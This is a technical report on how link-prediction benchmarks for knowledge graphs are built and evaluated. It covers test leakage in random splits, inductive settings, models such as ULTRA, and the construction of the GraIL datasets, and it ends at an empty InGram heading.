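# Knowledge-graph benchmarks and extrapolation: random splits, hidden overlap, and tests on separate domains

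## Link prediction in knowledge graphs and what can be new at test time

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each a triple of a head entity, a relation type and a tail entity. The entities are the things the graph describes, such as people, companies or proteins, and the relation types are the kinds of link that can hold between them. A knowledge graph is written G = (V, R, E), where V is a finite set of entities, R is a finite set of relation types and E ⊆ V × R × V is the set of facts. Large public examples include Freebase, Wikidata and the lexical database WordNet. Knowledge graphs are used in virtual assistants, online shops, medicine and materials science.

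All of these graphs have gaps, and link prediction is the task of filling them. A model receives a query with one entity missing, such as (head, relation type, ?), scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and ranks the entities by score. Researchers judge the model by how high it ranks the correct entities for facts they removed from the graph beforehand. The result depends a good deal on where the test graph comes from and how much it has in common with the training graphs.

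### A small example

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Double Equivariance for Inductive Link Prediction*, illustrate the task with one graph about Formula One racing and another about a company. A four-entity version of each, in the same spirit, looks like this:

| | Racing graph (2023 season) | Company graph |
|---|---|---|
| Known | (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Max Verstappen) | (Google, employee, Sanjay Ghemawat) |
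| Known | (Max Verstappen, teammate, Sergio Pérez) | (Sanjay Ghemawat, colleague, Jeff Dean) |
| Known | (Red Bull Racing, team principal, Christian Horner) | (Google, chief executive, Sundar Pichai) |
| Missing | (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Sergio Pérez) | (Google, employee, Jeff Dean) |
| Missing | (Sergio Pérez, teammate, Max Verstappen) | (Jeff Dean, colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat) |

Someone who had never heard of Formula One could still guess the first missing racing fact. If a team has a driver, and that driver has a teammate, the teammate probably drives for the team too. The same pattern, with company terms in place of racing terms, gives the first missing company fact.

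Each missing triple yields two queries, one for the tail, (Google, employee, ?), and one for the head, (?, employee, Jeff Dean). Models usually turn head queries into tail queries by adding an inverse of every relation type, so the head query here becomes (Jeff Dean, employee⁻¹, ?). In a separate task, relation prediction, the query is (Google, ?, Jeff Dean) and the candidates are relation types.

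### Filtered rank, MRR and Hits@k

A query can have several correct answers. Google has many employees, and a model that ranks Sanjay Ghemawat above Jeff Dean has made no mistake. The usual protocol therefore removes all other known correct answers before it counts. Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues (2026), in *Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link*, write this filtered rank as

rank(h, r, t) = 1 + |{ e ∈ V \ F : s(h, r, e) > s(h, r, t) }|

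where s is the model's score and F is the set of other entities known to answer the query correctly. In words, it is one plus the number of wrong candidates that score higher than the true answer. Read literally, the formula gives rank 1 to a model that scores all candidates equally, so an implementation needs some rule for ties.

Suppose that a model produces these scores for three queries on the company graph:

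| Query | True answer | Scores | Filtered rank | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Google, employee, ?) | Jeff Dean | Ghemawat 0.9, Dean 0.8, Pichai 0.3, Google 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| (?, employee, Jeff Dean) | Google | Ghemawat 0.6, Google 0.5, Pichai 0.2, Dean 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (Jeff Dean, colleague, ?) | Sanjay Ghemawat | Pichai 0.7, Google 0.4, Dean 0.3, Ghemawat 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of the last column, which is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58. Without the filter, Dean would have had rank 2 on the first query, and the MRR would have been about 0.42. Hits@k is the share of queries whose true answer has rank k or better, so here Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@3 is 2/3. Both metrics can penalize a correct answer that is missing from the graph. In the last query, Sundar Pichai is a colleague of Jeff Dean in any ordinary sense, but the graph has no such triple, so the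 protocol counts the answer as an error.

Hits@10 on this graph would be 1 for any model, since there are only four candidates. A milder form of the same effect appears in published results. Some evaluations rank the true answer against 50 randomly chosen wrong candidates instead of the whole graph, so random guessing gives a Hits@10 of 10/51, or 19.6%. Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, computed the metric both ways and found that the 50-candidate version overstates performance. Their test graphs have between about 1,000 and 120,000 entities, and ranking the true answer in the top 10 among all of those is much harder.

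### Training graph, inference graph and test triples

An evaluation uses three sets of facts. The model learns its weights from the training graph. The inference graph is the set of known facts that the model takes as input at test time, with its weights frozen. The test triples are the held-out facts that it must predict. Every entity and relation type in the test triples also occurs in the inference graph, but the triples themselves do not.

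If a model trains on the racing graph and is tested on the company graph, the three known company facts form the inference graph, and the two missing facts are the test triples. The model may use the fact that Ghemawat and Dean are colleagues but may not adjust its weights to fit it. Researchers call this a zero-shot test. A knowledge-graph foundation model is trained once on some graphs and is meant to work zero-shot on any other.

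Papers vary more in where their validation data come from. In *InGram*, Lee, Chung and Whang (2023) divide the facts of the test-time graph 3:1:1 into known facts, validation triples and test triples, and tune their model's settings on the validation triples. The model's weights never depend on the new graph, but settings such as layer sizes do. Zhou and colleagues instead validate on the graph they train on and apply the result directly to the other one, which is closer to what a user with an unfamiliar graph would face.

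### Three settings

The relation between the two vocabularies, that of the training graph and that of the inference graph, defines the setting.

| Setting | Entities | Relation types | Example after training on the racing graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive | V_inf = V_train | R_inf = R_train | predict a missing fact about Red Bull Racing |
| New-entity | V_inf ∩ V_train = ∅ | R_inf ⊆ R_train | predict drivers for Mercedes from a graph about that team |
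| Fully inductive | V_inf ∩ V_train = ∅ | R_inf ⊄ R_train | predict employees of Google |

Definitions of these settings differ slightly between papers. Galkin and colleagues also call a setting inductive when the inference graph extends the training graph with new entities. In their hardest case, the two graphs share no relation types, while Lee and colleagues allow mixtures and vary the ratio of old to new relation types. A model that can handle the fully inductive setting can also run in the two easier ones.

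The name of the last setting, "fully inductive", has two meanings in the literature. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Message Passing for Fully Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, use it for tests with both new entities and new relation types. They note that earlier work used it for tests with new entities but no new relation types, in contrast to "semi-inductive" tests, in which each new entity has a link to an old one. Gesese, Sack and Alam (2022), in *RAILD*, keep the earlier meaning and coin "truly inductive" for tests with new relation types. "Fully inductive" scores from different papers may therefore come from different settings. The rest of this report uses the term as Geng and colleagues do.

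### Why one vector per entity is not enough

TransE, an early and influential model, learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation type. It scores a triple by

s(h, r, t) = −‖e_h + w_r − e_t‖

where e_h and e_t are the vectors of the two entities and w_r is that of the relation type. Training moves the vectors until Red Bull Racing plus racing driver lands close to Max Verstappen. The position of each entity therefore comes entirely from the training triples in which that entity occurs.

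Google does not appear in the training data, so it has no vector, and neither does Jeff Dean. If the programmer gave them random vectors, the distance between them would be meaningless. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (Zhu, 2024) describes this as a limitation of all embedding methods, which can make predictions only about entities they were trained on. Handling new entities requires retraining on the enlarged graph, which Gesese and colleagues call expensive. Some graph neural networks have the same limitation because they also store a vector for every entity in their weights.

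Models for the new-entity setting drop the stored entity vectors. For each query, NBFNet, developed by Zhu and colleagues, computes a representation of every entity from the paths that connect the query entity to it. For the query (Mercedes, racing driver, ?), it labels Mercedes with the learned vector for racing driver and gives all other entities zeros. It then runs message passing, in which every node repeatedly updates its vector from those of its neighbours. If the graph has the facts (Mercedes, racing driver, Lewis Hamilton) and (Lewis Hamilton, teammate, George Russell), then Russell's final vector depends on the path "racing driver, then teammate" and not on his name. The same path also occurs in the Red Bull graph.

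NBFNet still needs a learned vector for each relation type. It has one for racing driver but none for employee, so it fails on the company graph for the same reason that TransE fails on Mercedes.

### How ULTRA handles new relation types

Galkin and colleagues' model, ULTRA, applies the same solution to relation types. It uses three steps to describe each relation type by its position relative to the others. An example query is (Google, employee, ?).

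1. ULTRA builds a relation graph, whose nodes are the relation types employee, colleague and chief executive. (It also adds their inverses, which the example leaves out.) Two relation types get an edge if some entity takes part in both, and there are four types of edge, according to the entity's place in each. Google is the head of both employee and chief executive, so a head-to-head edge joins these two. Sanjay Ghemawat is the tail of employee and the head of colleague, which gives a tail-to-head edge from employee to colleague and a head-to-tail edge back. The fourth type, tail-to-tail, does not occur yet. It would appear if the missing fact (Google, employee, Jeff Dean) entered the graph, because Dean would then be the tail of both employee and colleague.

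2. It passes messages on the relation graph. The node for employee, the relation type in the query, starts with a vector of ones and the other nodes start with zeros. In each layer, a node multiplies the vector of each neighbour, element by element, by a learned vector for the type of edge between them. It adds up the results and combines the sum with its own vector in a learned linear layer. At the end every relation type has a vector that encodes how it stands to employee in this particular graph.

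3. It passes messages on the original graph with a second network of the NBFNet kind. Google starts with the vector that employee received in the previous step, and all other entities start with zeros. Messages travel along the triples, and the relation vectors from the previous step determine how each triple transforms them. One layer carries information to Ghemawat and Pichai, and a second carries it on to Dean by way of colleague. A small final network turns each entity's vector into a score.

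ULTRA's learned weights are essentially vectors for the four types of edge and the layers that combine them, about 177,000 parameters in all. None is tied to a particular entity or relation type. Galkin and colleagues trained the weights on three graphs, derived from Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata.

ULTRA performs the same calculation for the query (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, ?) on the racing graph because the two graphs have the same shape. It therefore gives Sergio Pérez exactly the same score as Jeff Dean. Zhou and colleagues proved the general property, which they call double equivariance. If a graph's entities and relation types are renamed, each triple keeps its score.

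Experiments that remove or simplify parts of the design suggest which ones matter. Galkin and colleagues report that the full model has a zero-shot MRR of 0.366, averaged over 54 test graphs. Merging the four edge types into one lowers it to 0.316. If the relation network also starts from random vectors, which don't mark the relation type in the query, the MRR drops to 0.192. In *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?*, Huang, Barceló and colleagues (2025) removed edge types from a closely related model and tested it on 51 graphs. The MRR was 0.370 with all the pairwise edge types, 0.361 with only head-to-tail edges, and 0.082 with no relation graph. Merging edge types seems to hurt more than leaving some out, although the two groups used different networks, so the comparison is loose.

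### InGram, TRIX and MOTIF

Several other models share this two-level plan and differ mainly in the relation graph. InGram, which predates ULTRA, connects two relation types with a single edge, weighted by how many entities they share and how often. It starts from random vectors, so its scores change from one run to the next. *TRIX* (Zhang, Galkin and colleagues, 2025) records which entities two relation types share, whereas ULTRA records only that they share some. TRIX also alternates between updating relation vectors and entity vectors. MOTIF, from Huang and colleagues, adds patterns that involve three or more relation types at once, such as a chain of three triples, whereas each edge in ULTRA connects only two.

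The changes in TRIX and MOTIF make both models strictly more expressive than ULTRA, so they can distinguish some triples that ULTRA must score the same. The gains available from such changes are limited. Huang and colleagues point out that NBFNet, which learns a separate vector for each relation type, is also strictly more expressive than ULTRA as long as the relation types stay the same. A model that ignores names loses any information they carry, but it can run on graphs whose names did not appear in training. RAILD instead uses a language model to encode the textual descriptions of entities and relation types. Since the description of a relation type may be very short or missing, RAILD can also derive features for relation types from the graph itself, using a network that links relation types that share entities.

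### New names and new distributions

A test that moves from a racing graph with Red Bull Racing to a company graph with Google meets the strictest definition of the fully inductive setting, because every entity and relation type is new. But the two graphs have the same structure and differ only in the names of their entities and relation types, so ULTRA treats them as the same graph.

A taxonomy of living things might have only a few relation types, long chains of "parent of" triples and hardly any entities that play the role of a team or an employer, so the patterns that helped in racing might be absent or even misleading. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that transfer assumes the test graph shares certain structural patterns with the training graph. New names don't affect that assumption, but a new distribution, meaning a graph that comes from a different generating process and has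 a different structure, tests whether it holds.

Most link prediction benchmarks introduce only new names at test time, if they introduce anything new. Their builders split one source graph by triples, entities or relation types, so a high score shows that a model can generalize from one part of that graph to another. How well the score predicts performance on a graph from a different field depends on what the parts still have in common after the split.

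## What a random split of triples leaves shared between training and test

The simplest way to split a source graph is to divide its triples at random. The builder usually goes through these steps:

1. Collect the triples of the source graph, often after discarding rare entities and relation types.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Assign most of them, say 90%, to the training graph, and divide the rest between a validation set and a test set.
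4. In some cases, delete held-out triples whose entities no longer occur in the training graph.

The training graph then doubles as the inference graph, which makes this the transductive setting.

A random split gives every triple the same chance of becoming a test triple, whatever the triple is about. If 5% of the triples in a company graph have the relation type employee, then about 5% of the test triples will too. The same goes for the share of triples about Google, or the share that connect two people. The training and test sets differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as the sets grow. A regularity that a model learns from the training triples will therefore nearly always hold for the test triples.

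A random split gives an in-distribution test in the more common sense of the term, because the same process generated the training and test data. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) instead calls generalization in this task always out-of-distribution, because the training and test triples are disjoint. A model could indeed put nearly all its probability on the training triples and leave little for the others. But disjoint sets can still come from the same source, like two hands dealt from one deck of cards.

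### How often a test entity is new

Suppose the builder holds out a share q of all triples, for validation and testing together. Take a test triple whose head occurs in d triples in all. The head is new to the model only if the split also held out its other d − 1 triples. Each of these has a probability of about q of being among the held-out triples, so

P(head unseen in training) ≈ q^(d−1)

With q = 0.1 and d = 3, this is 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%. The same formula works for the tail and for the relation type. It drops very quickly as d grows:

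| Triples with the entity (d) | q = 0.1 | FB15k-237 (q ≈ 0.123) | WN18RR (q ≈ 0.066) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

FB15k-237 and WN18RR are two standard benchmarks, taken from Freebase and WordNet respectively. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, 237 relation types and 272,115 training triples, plus 17,535 for validation and 20,466 for testing. Each triple links two entities, so the average entity occurs in 2 × 310,116 / 14,541 ≈ 43 triples. In a random split of these proportions, the chance that a test entity with 43 triples appears in no training triple is about 10⁻³⁸.

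Practically all the test entities that are missing from training are ones with few triples. The documentation of AmpliGraph, a software library for knowledge-graph embeddings, lists 29 such unseen entities in FB15k-237. They occur in 28 triples, or 0.14% of the test triples. Unseen relation types are even rarer. The average relation type has about 1,300 triples. Even if a relation type had only ten, and one of them was in the test set, the chance that none of the others was in training would be about 6 in a billion.

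WN18RR is much sparser, with about 4.5 triples per entity, and 210 of its 3,134 test triples (6.7%) contain an entity unseen in training. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) treats these triples as impossible to predict reasonably, which is right for a model that stores one vector per entity. In *Relational Pattern Benchmarking on the Knowledge Graph Link Prediction Task* (2021), by Sadeghi, Abdul Malik and colleagues, the Hits@10 of one such model on symmetric relation types from Freebase fell from 0.88 to 0 when all test entities were new. New entities enter a random split mainly by accident, and AmpliGraph's loader for WN18RR removes the affected triples by default.

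### The inverse-relation leak in FB15k and WN18

A random split can also separate two triples that express the same fact. WordNet stores many of its links in both directions, for example (feline, hyponym, cat) and (cat, hypernym, feline). If one of them becomes a test triple, the other is in the training graph with probability 1 − q. A model can then answer the query by reversing a triple from the training graph.

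This happened on a large scale in FB15k and WN18, the predecessors of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, which were introduced with TransE in 2013. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, Toutanova and Chen (2015) found that 80.9% of test triples in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18 joined two entities that already had a direct link in the training graph, in either direction. If every triple had exactly one partner linking the same two entities, the formula 1 − q would give 81.6% and 93.4%. The close match for WN18 suggests that nearly every triple in it had a partner. FB15k is harder to interpret because some pairs of entities have several links and others have only one.

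To see how much this mattered, Toutanova and Chen trained a simple model that uses only direct links between two entities. It learns a weight for each combination of an existing link and a queried relation type, such as "hypernym in one direction, hyponym in the other". It has no entity vectors and can't use paths of two or more triples. They compared it with DistMult, an embedding model that scores a triple by multiplying the vectors of its head, relation type and tail element by element and adding up the results. On FB15k, with the candidates limited to entities of a suitable type, the direct-link model had an MRR of 0.791, compared with 0.631 for DistMult.

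They then built FB15k-237 to remove the problem. They took the 401 most frequent relation types and grouped those whose entity pairs overlapped by at least 97%, in the same or the opposite direction. Keeping one relation type from each group left 237. They also deleted every validation and test triple whose entities had a direct link in the training graph. On the new dataset, the direct-link model's MRR was 0.063, while DistMult's was 0.253.

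Researchers nevertheless kept using the old datasets. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, showed how serious the leak was with an even simpler model, which has no trained weights. It treats two relation types r₁ and r₂ as inverses if (s, r₁, o) and (o, r₂, s) occur together in the training graph with a frequency of at least 0.99 minus the held-out share. The subtraction allows for pairs that the split has broken up. For a test triple with k inverse matches outside the test set, the model draws a rank at random from the top k. If there are no matches, it draws one from the whole list.

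The table gives the MRR of this inverse rule and three embedding models before and after the repair. ComplEx is a version of DistMult that uses complex numbers, and ConvE is the convolutional network that Dettmers and colleagues proposed.

| Model | WN18 | WN18RR | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse rule | 0.963 | 0.35 | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| DistMult | 0.822 | 0.43 | 0.654 | 0.241 |
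| ComplEx | 0.941 | 0.44 | 0.692 | 0.247 |
| ConvE | 0.943 | 0.43 | 0.657 | 0.325 |

The inverse rule beat every trained model in the comparison on WN18 but was close to useless on FB15k-237. WN18RR, which Dettmers and colleagues created, retains more of the overlap between training and test than FB15k-237 does, because it still has symmetric relation types such as "similar to". The rule can reverse those too, and it reaches about four fifths of ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR.

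Benchmark builders still have to check for such leaks. *FactNet* (2026) describes a large multilingual knowledge graph in which several detailed statements can reduce to the same triple. Its builders removed about 2% of the validation and test triples to keep identical triples off both sides of the split. Such repairs remove particular shortcuts, but the remaining test triples still come from the same graph as the training triples, with the same entities and relation types.

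### The direction of inference

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, raise another objection to random splits. Many facts follow from others by a rule, but a random split ignores which triple is the conclusion. For example, if Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Cleo's mother, then Ann is Cleo's grandmother. When a random split holds out exactly one of these three triples, it holds out the conclusion only a third of the time.

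In the other cases the model has to recover a premise, which may not be possible. Suppose the training graph contains the facts that Ann is Cleo's grandmother and Beth is Cleo's mother. Ann could be Beth's mother, but she could also be the mother of Cleo's father. Even if the split holds out the conclusion, the probability that both premises remain in the training graph is only about (1 − q)², or 81% for q = 0.1. The probability is lower for rules with more premises. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model failed to learn the rule.

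Liu and colleagues also criticize how researchers make false triples for tests in which a model must tell true from false. Researchers typically replace one entity in a true triple with a random one, which makes the false triple easy to reject. Suppose the correct rule is that a parent who gave birth to a child is its mother, but a model has learned that every parent is a mother. The model will classify fathers as mothers, but random replacement will rarely pair a father with his own child, so the test will miss the error.

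Their alternative builds the test from rules:

1. Choose a type of rule, such as symmetry or the two-step chain in the grandmother example. Fill in relation types from an existing graph, and keep the rules whose premises match many sets of triples.
2. Apply the rules to the graph and collect the new triples that they produce. Put the whole original graph and 80% of the sampled conclusions in the training set, and divide the other conclusions equally between validation and test. The model can then see complete examples of each rule in training, and every test triple has its premises there.
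3. Generate false triples that expose wrong rules. One method deletes premises from a correct rule, applies the weakened version, and uses the resulting triples that are not among the positive examples.

Liu and colleagues made 37 benchmarks in this way from the graphs behind FB15k-237 and WN18RR and from a synthetic graph. They tested eight systems. The choice of false triples had a clear effect. For rules of the form "if two relation types both hold between a pair of entities, so does a third", the average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.960 with random replacement to 0.856 with weakened rules. (This metric is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of true and false triples.)

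They also examined the rules found by AnyBURL, a program that mines logical rules from graphs. For one complex type of rule, these rules implied 99.5% of the oversimplified versions, which explains why AnyBURL accepted many false triples.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all systems did much worse on the new benchmarks than on standard ones, but the ranking results are more mixed. DistMult's MRR for two-step chains was 0.082 on the Freebase graph, below the 0.241 that Dettmers and colleagues reported for the ordinary split, and 0.647 on the WordNet graph, above the 0.43 they reported.

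The rules don't have to make sense. One possible rule is that if X speaks Y, then X is located in Y. This is deliberate, because the aim is to test whether a model can learn a rule of a given form, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how well the model predicts real facts. The test is still in-distribution, because step 2 divides the conclusions of each rule at random.

### InferWiki and predictable test triples

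Cao, Ji and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed a rule-based split for real facts in *Are Missing Links Predictable?*, because they were concerned that random splits produce many test triples that are either impossible or pointless to predict. One query in FB15k-237 is for the location of a person called David. The answer is Florida, but the related training triples show only that David was born in Atlanta and is American. Another query is for a month in which people travel to Zurich. The training graph lists the other eleven months, so the answer has to be October.

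The InferWiki dataset comes from Wikidata. AnyBURL was run on 8.6 million triples to find rules, and about 169,000 of them were kept. These rules were then applied to a smaller set of 1.3 million triples. The premises went into the training set and the conclusions into the test set, so every positive test triple can be reached from the training data by a chain of reasoning. Some of the conclusions were not in Wikidata, and human annotators labelled 4,053 of these as true, false or unknown.

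The strength of that guarantee depends on how reliable the rules are. The larger version of InferWiki uses rules with a confidence as low as 0.1, meaning the conclusion holds in about one in ten cases where the premises do. The smaller version keeps only positive triples with a confidence of at least 0.6. ConvE has an MRR of 0.575 on the larger version and 0.748 on the smaller one. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller version's more reliable rules and denser graph.

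They also applied their method to CoDEx-M, an existing Wikidata benchmark with a random split. Of its 20,622 validation and test triples, only 7,050, about a third, followed from the training data by one of the mined rules. The rest may still be predictable, since AnyBURL finds only certain forms of rule and ran for just 500 seconds. But with the same training data, most models scored higher on the triples that followed from a rule than on the full test set. A random split can therefore lower scores by including test facts without supporting evidence, as well as raise them through overlap such as the inverse triples in FB15k.

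Liu and colleagues argue that InferWiki gives a model no examples to learn a rule from, because all conclusions go into the test set and the model never sees a rule's premises and conclusion together in training. This seems to overstate the problem in the actual data. ConvE could hardly reach an MRR of 0.748 without usable examples of the patterns in the training triples, and the premises of one rule can contain examples of another. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a different bias in favor of AnyBURL, which was used to help choose the test triples and so probably scores higher on them.

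### Unseen entities in Wikidata5M

Rule-based splits change which facts a model must predict, but the model has still seen the entities in training. In *A Benchmark for Semi-Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2023) measured link prediction for new entities that join a known graph. Their benchmark, Wikidata5M-SI, has a training graph with 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million triples.

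The benchmark holds out 500 entities for validation and another 500 for testing, and all their triples are removed from the training graph. Each of these entities had between 11 and 20 triples, because a very well-connected entity is unlikely to be new in practice. The benchmark keeps 11 triples for each. One is the test triple, and the model may read up to ten others as context. Models can also be given no text, entity names, or full descriptions.

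For comparison, Kochsiek and Gemulla report the MRR on ordinary test triples in which the query entity was in the training graph but had at most ten triples. These are some of the results:

| Model | Information about entities | Rare but known entity | Unseen, no context | Unseen, 10 context triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx, adapted | graph only | 0.523 | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| DistMult, adapted | graph only | 0.512 | – | 0.333 |
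| KGT5 | names | 0.542 | 0.310 | – |
| KGT5 | descriptions | 0.728 | 0.470 | – |
| KGT5-context | descriptions | 0.777 | 0.417 | 0.437 |

The adapted ComplEx fits a vector for the new entity with a single training step on the context triples. The adapted DistMult computes the new entity's vector from the vectors of the neighbouring entities and relation types. KGT5 is a text model that generates the name of the answer, and KGT5-context also reads the known triples of the query entity.

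Every model tested loses at least a third of its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) when the entity is new, and even ten known facts about the entity don't fully make up the loss. Entity descriptions help a great deal, partly because they often reveal the answer. In a sample of 100 validation triples, the description contained the answer in 44 cases and allowed a reader to deduce it in another 10.

The adapted DistMult has a lower MRR over all ordinary test triples (0.294) than for unseen entities (0.333). Models are better at predicting a new kind of fact about an entity, such as a birthplace, than another answer to a question that already has many, such as a further award. Well-connected entities produce more queries of the second, harder kind. Comparing unseen entities with rare ones avoids most of this problem, though the two sets of queries still differ somewhat in their relation types.

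In this benchmark, the new entity has known neighbours and uses only known relation types. In benchmarks with disjoint entity sets, the neighbours are new too.

### When a random split is the right test

Someone filling gaps in a single graph does not need a model that works on other graphs. The entities and relation types are known in advance, and the model can train on all of them. If the missing facts are a random sample of the true ones, a random split imitates the task exactly, and the test score is an unbiased estimate of how well a model trained on that much data will do. Liu and colleagues accept that random splits are well suited to testing whether a model has learned the distribution of triples. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation in language processing, warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates but concludes that the right split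 depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Some of the overlap can be considered legitimate. Toutanova and Chen concede that direct links between test entities could occur in a realistic application, but they removed these links to make the test less trivial. Cao and colleagues regard symmetry and inversion as ordinary patterns of inference that a benchmark should limit but not exclude. FB15k is still a poor guide to a model's usefulness, because a simple rule can fill in the missing inverses in a database that records both directions of a relation.

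The assumption about missing facts is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that over 93% of the people in Freebase have no recorded place of birth. A random split draws its test triples from the recorded facts, so a relation type with few recorded facts gets few test queries, even if many of its facts are missing. People with a recorded birthplace are probably also better documented in other ways, which makes their facts easier to predict. The score may therefore be too high even for the graph it comes from. The statistical argument does not apply at all to a graph from another field, because a random sample of Freebase triples is not a random sample of, for example, protein interactions.

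## How graphs with new entities and relation types are cut from one source graph

A test with new entities needs one graph for training and another, with different entities, for the model to complete at test time. Models such as NBFNet can only run on relation types that they saw in training, so the test graph can't contain any others. The documentation of PyKEEN, a software library for knowledge-graph embeddings, makes this a condition for its datasets. Graphs from separate sources rarely meet it, so benchmark builders cut both graphs from a single source. They continued to do so for models that accept new relation types. Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, note that all the datasets for testing on new entities, with or without new relation types, were subsets of existing transductive benchmarks.

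### GraIL: two subgraphs with no shared entities

*Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning* (Teru, Denis and Hamilton, 2020) introduced the most common datasets for the new-entity setting, along with GraIL, a model that scores a triple by running a graph neural network on the paths between its two entities. The source graphs are FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995. The facts in NELL-995 were extracted from text by a program called NELL.

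The input is a source graph, a number of root entities for each of the two new graphs, a number of hops k and a cap on neighbours. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the roots for the training graph at random.
2. Collect the entities within k hops of any root, up to the cap. These entities and the triples between them form the training graph.
3. Delete the training graph's entities from the source graph, together with every triple that contains one of them.
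4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the remainder to get the test-time graph.
5. Drop any test-time triple whose relation type does not occur in the training graph.
6. Hold out 10% of the test-time graph as test triples. The known facts that remain form the inference graph.

Teru and colleagues describe the sampling in one short paragraph and leave out some of the settings. Shomer and colleagues give k = 2 and a cap of 50, but the number of roots is unknown. Step 5 is also a reconstruction, because the original paper states the condition on relation types without explaining how the datasets came to meet it. Step 3 has to delete entities as well as the triples already used, because otherwise an entity in the training graph could reappear at test time with its remaining triples.

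### A worked example

In this example, the source graph has 12 triples about Formula One in 2023, with k = 2, one root per graph and no cap. The first root is Red Bull Racing and the second is Mercedes.

| | Triple | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Max Verstappen) | training graph |
| 2 | (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Sergio Pérez) | training graph |
| 3 | (Max Verstappen, teammate, Sergio Pérez) | training graph |
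| 4 | (Red Bull Racing, team principal, Christian Horner) | training graph |
| 5 | (Max Verstappen, residence, Monaco) | training graph |
| 6 | (Lewis Hamilton, residence, Monaco) | deleted in step 3 |
| 7 | (Toto Wolff, residence, Monaco) | deleted in step 3 |
| 8 | (Mercedes, racing driver, Lewis Hamilton) | inference graph |
| 9 | (Mercedes, racing driver, George Russell) | test triple |
| 10 | (Lewis Hamilton, teammate, George Russell) | inference graph |
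| 11 | (Mercedes, team principal, Toto Wolff) | inference graph |
| 12 | (Toto Wolff, spouse, Susie Wolff) | deleted in step 5 |

Verstappen, Pérez and Horner are one hop from Red Bull Racing, and Monaco is two hops away, through Verstappen. Hamilton and Wolff are three hops away and are not in the training graph. But Monaco is now a training entity, so triples 6 and 7 must be removed.

The second round starts from Mercedes and collects Hamilton, Russell and both Wolffs. The training graph has no "spouse" triple, so step 5 removes triple 12, and Susie Wolff with it. Step 6 then holds out triple 9, and the model has to answer (Mercedes, racing driver, ?). The answer follows from the rule that a driver's teammate drives for the same team, which triples 1 to 3 illustrate. Triples 8 to 11 are the same as triples 1 to 4 except for the names.

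A less fortunate root would have ruined the dataset. Two hops from Monaco reach every entity except Horner, which leaves nothing for the test-time graph. Real graphs have well-connected entities like this too, and the cap limits the damage. Shomer and colleagues ran the procedure on FB15k-237 with 20 roots for the test-time graph and different numbers of roots for the training graph:

| Training roots | Triples in training graph | Triples in test-time graph |
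|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91,843 | 18,370 |
| 20 | 149,635 | 8,258 |
| 40 | 210,109 | 973 |

Even with ten roots, about 60% of the source's triples end up in neither graph.

### The twelve GraIL datasets

Teru and colleagues made four versions from each source. The sizes below are those of Geng and colleagues, with held-out triples included.

| Dataset | Training: relation types | Entities | Triples | Test time: relation types | Entities | Triples |
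|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR v1 | 9 | 2,746 | 6,678 | 8 | 922 | 1,991 |
| WN18RR v2 | 10 | 6,954 | 18,968 | 10 | 2,757 | 4,863 |
| WN18RR v3 | 11 | 12,078 | 32,150 | 11 | 5,084 | 7,470 |
| WN18RR v4 | 9 | 3,861 | 9,842 | 9 | 7,084 | 15,157 |
| FB15k-237 v1 | 180 | 1,594 | 5,226 | 142 | 1,093 | 2,404 |
| FB15k-237 v2 | 200 | 2,608 | 12,085 | 172 | 1,660 | 5,092 |
| FB15k-237 v3 | 215 | 3,668 | 22,394 | 183 | 2,501 | 9,137 |
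| FB15k-237 v4 | 219 | 4,707 | 33,916 | 200 | 3,051 | 14,554 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 14 | 3,103 | 5,540 | 14 | 225 | 1,034 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 88 | 2,564 | 10,109 | 79 | 2,086 | 5,521 |
| NELL-995 v3 | 142 | 4,647 | 20,117 | 122 | 3,566 | 9,668 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 76 | 2,092 | 9,289 | 61 | 2,795 | 8,520 |

The versions are supposed to increase in size, but v4 of WN18RR and NELL-995 has a smaller training graph than v3. Some counts in the original paper also differ from newer ones. In *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024) noted this difference for the relation types and found no explanation. The newer counts look more reliable. The original gives 10,915 entities for the training graph of NELL-995 v1, and with only 5,540 triples, hardly any two triples would share an entity.

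The datasets are still in use. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) lists all twelve as standard benchmarks.

### InGram: a second split, by relation type

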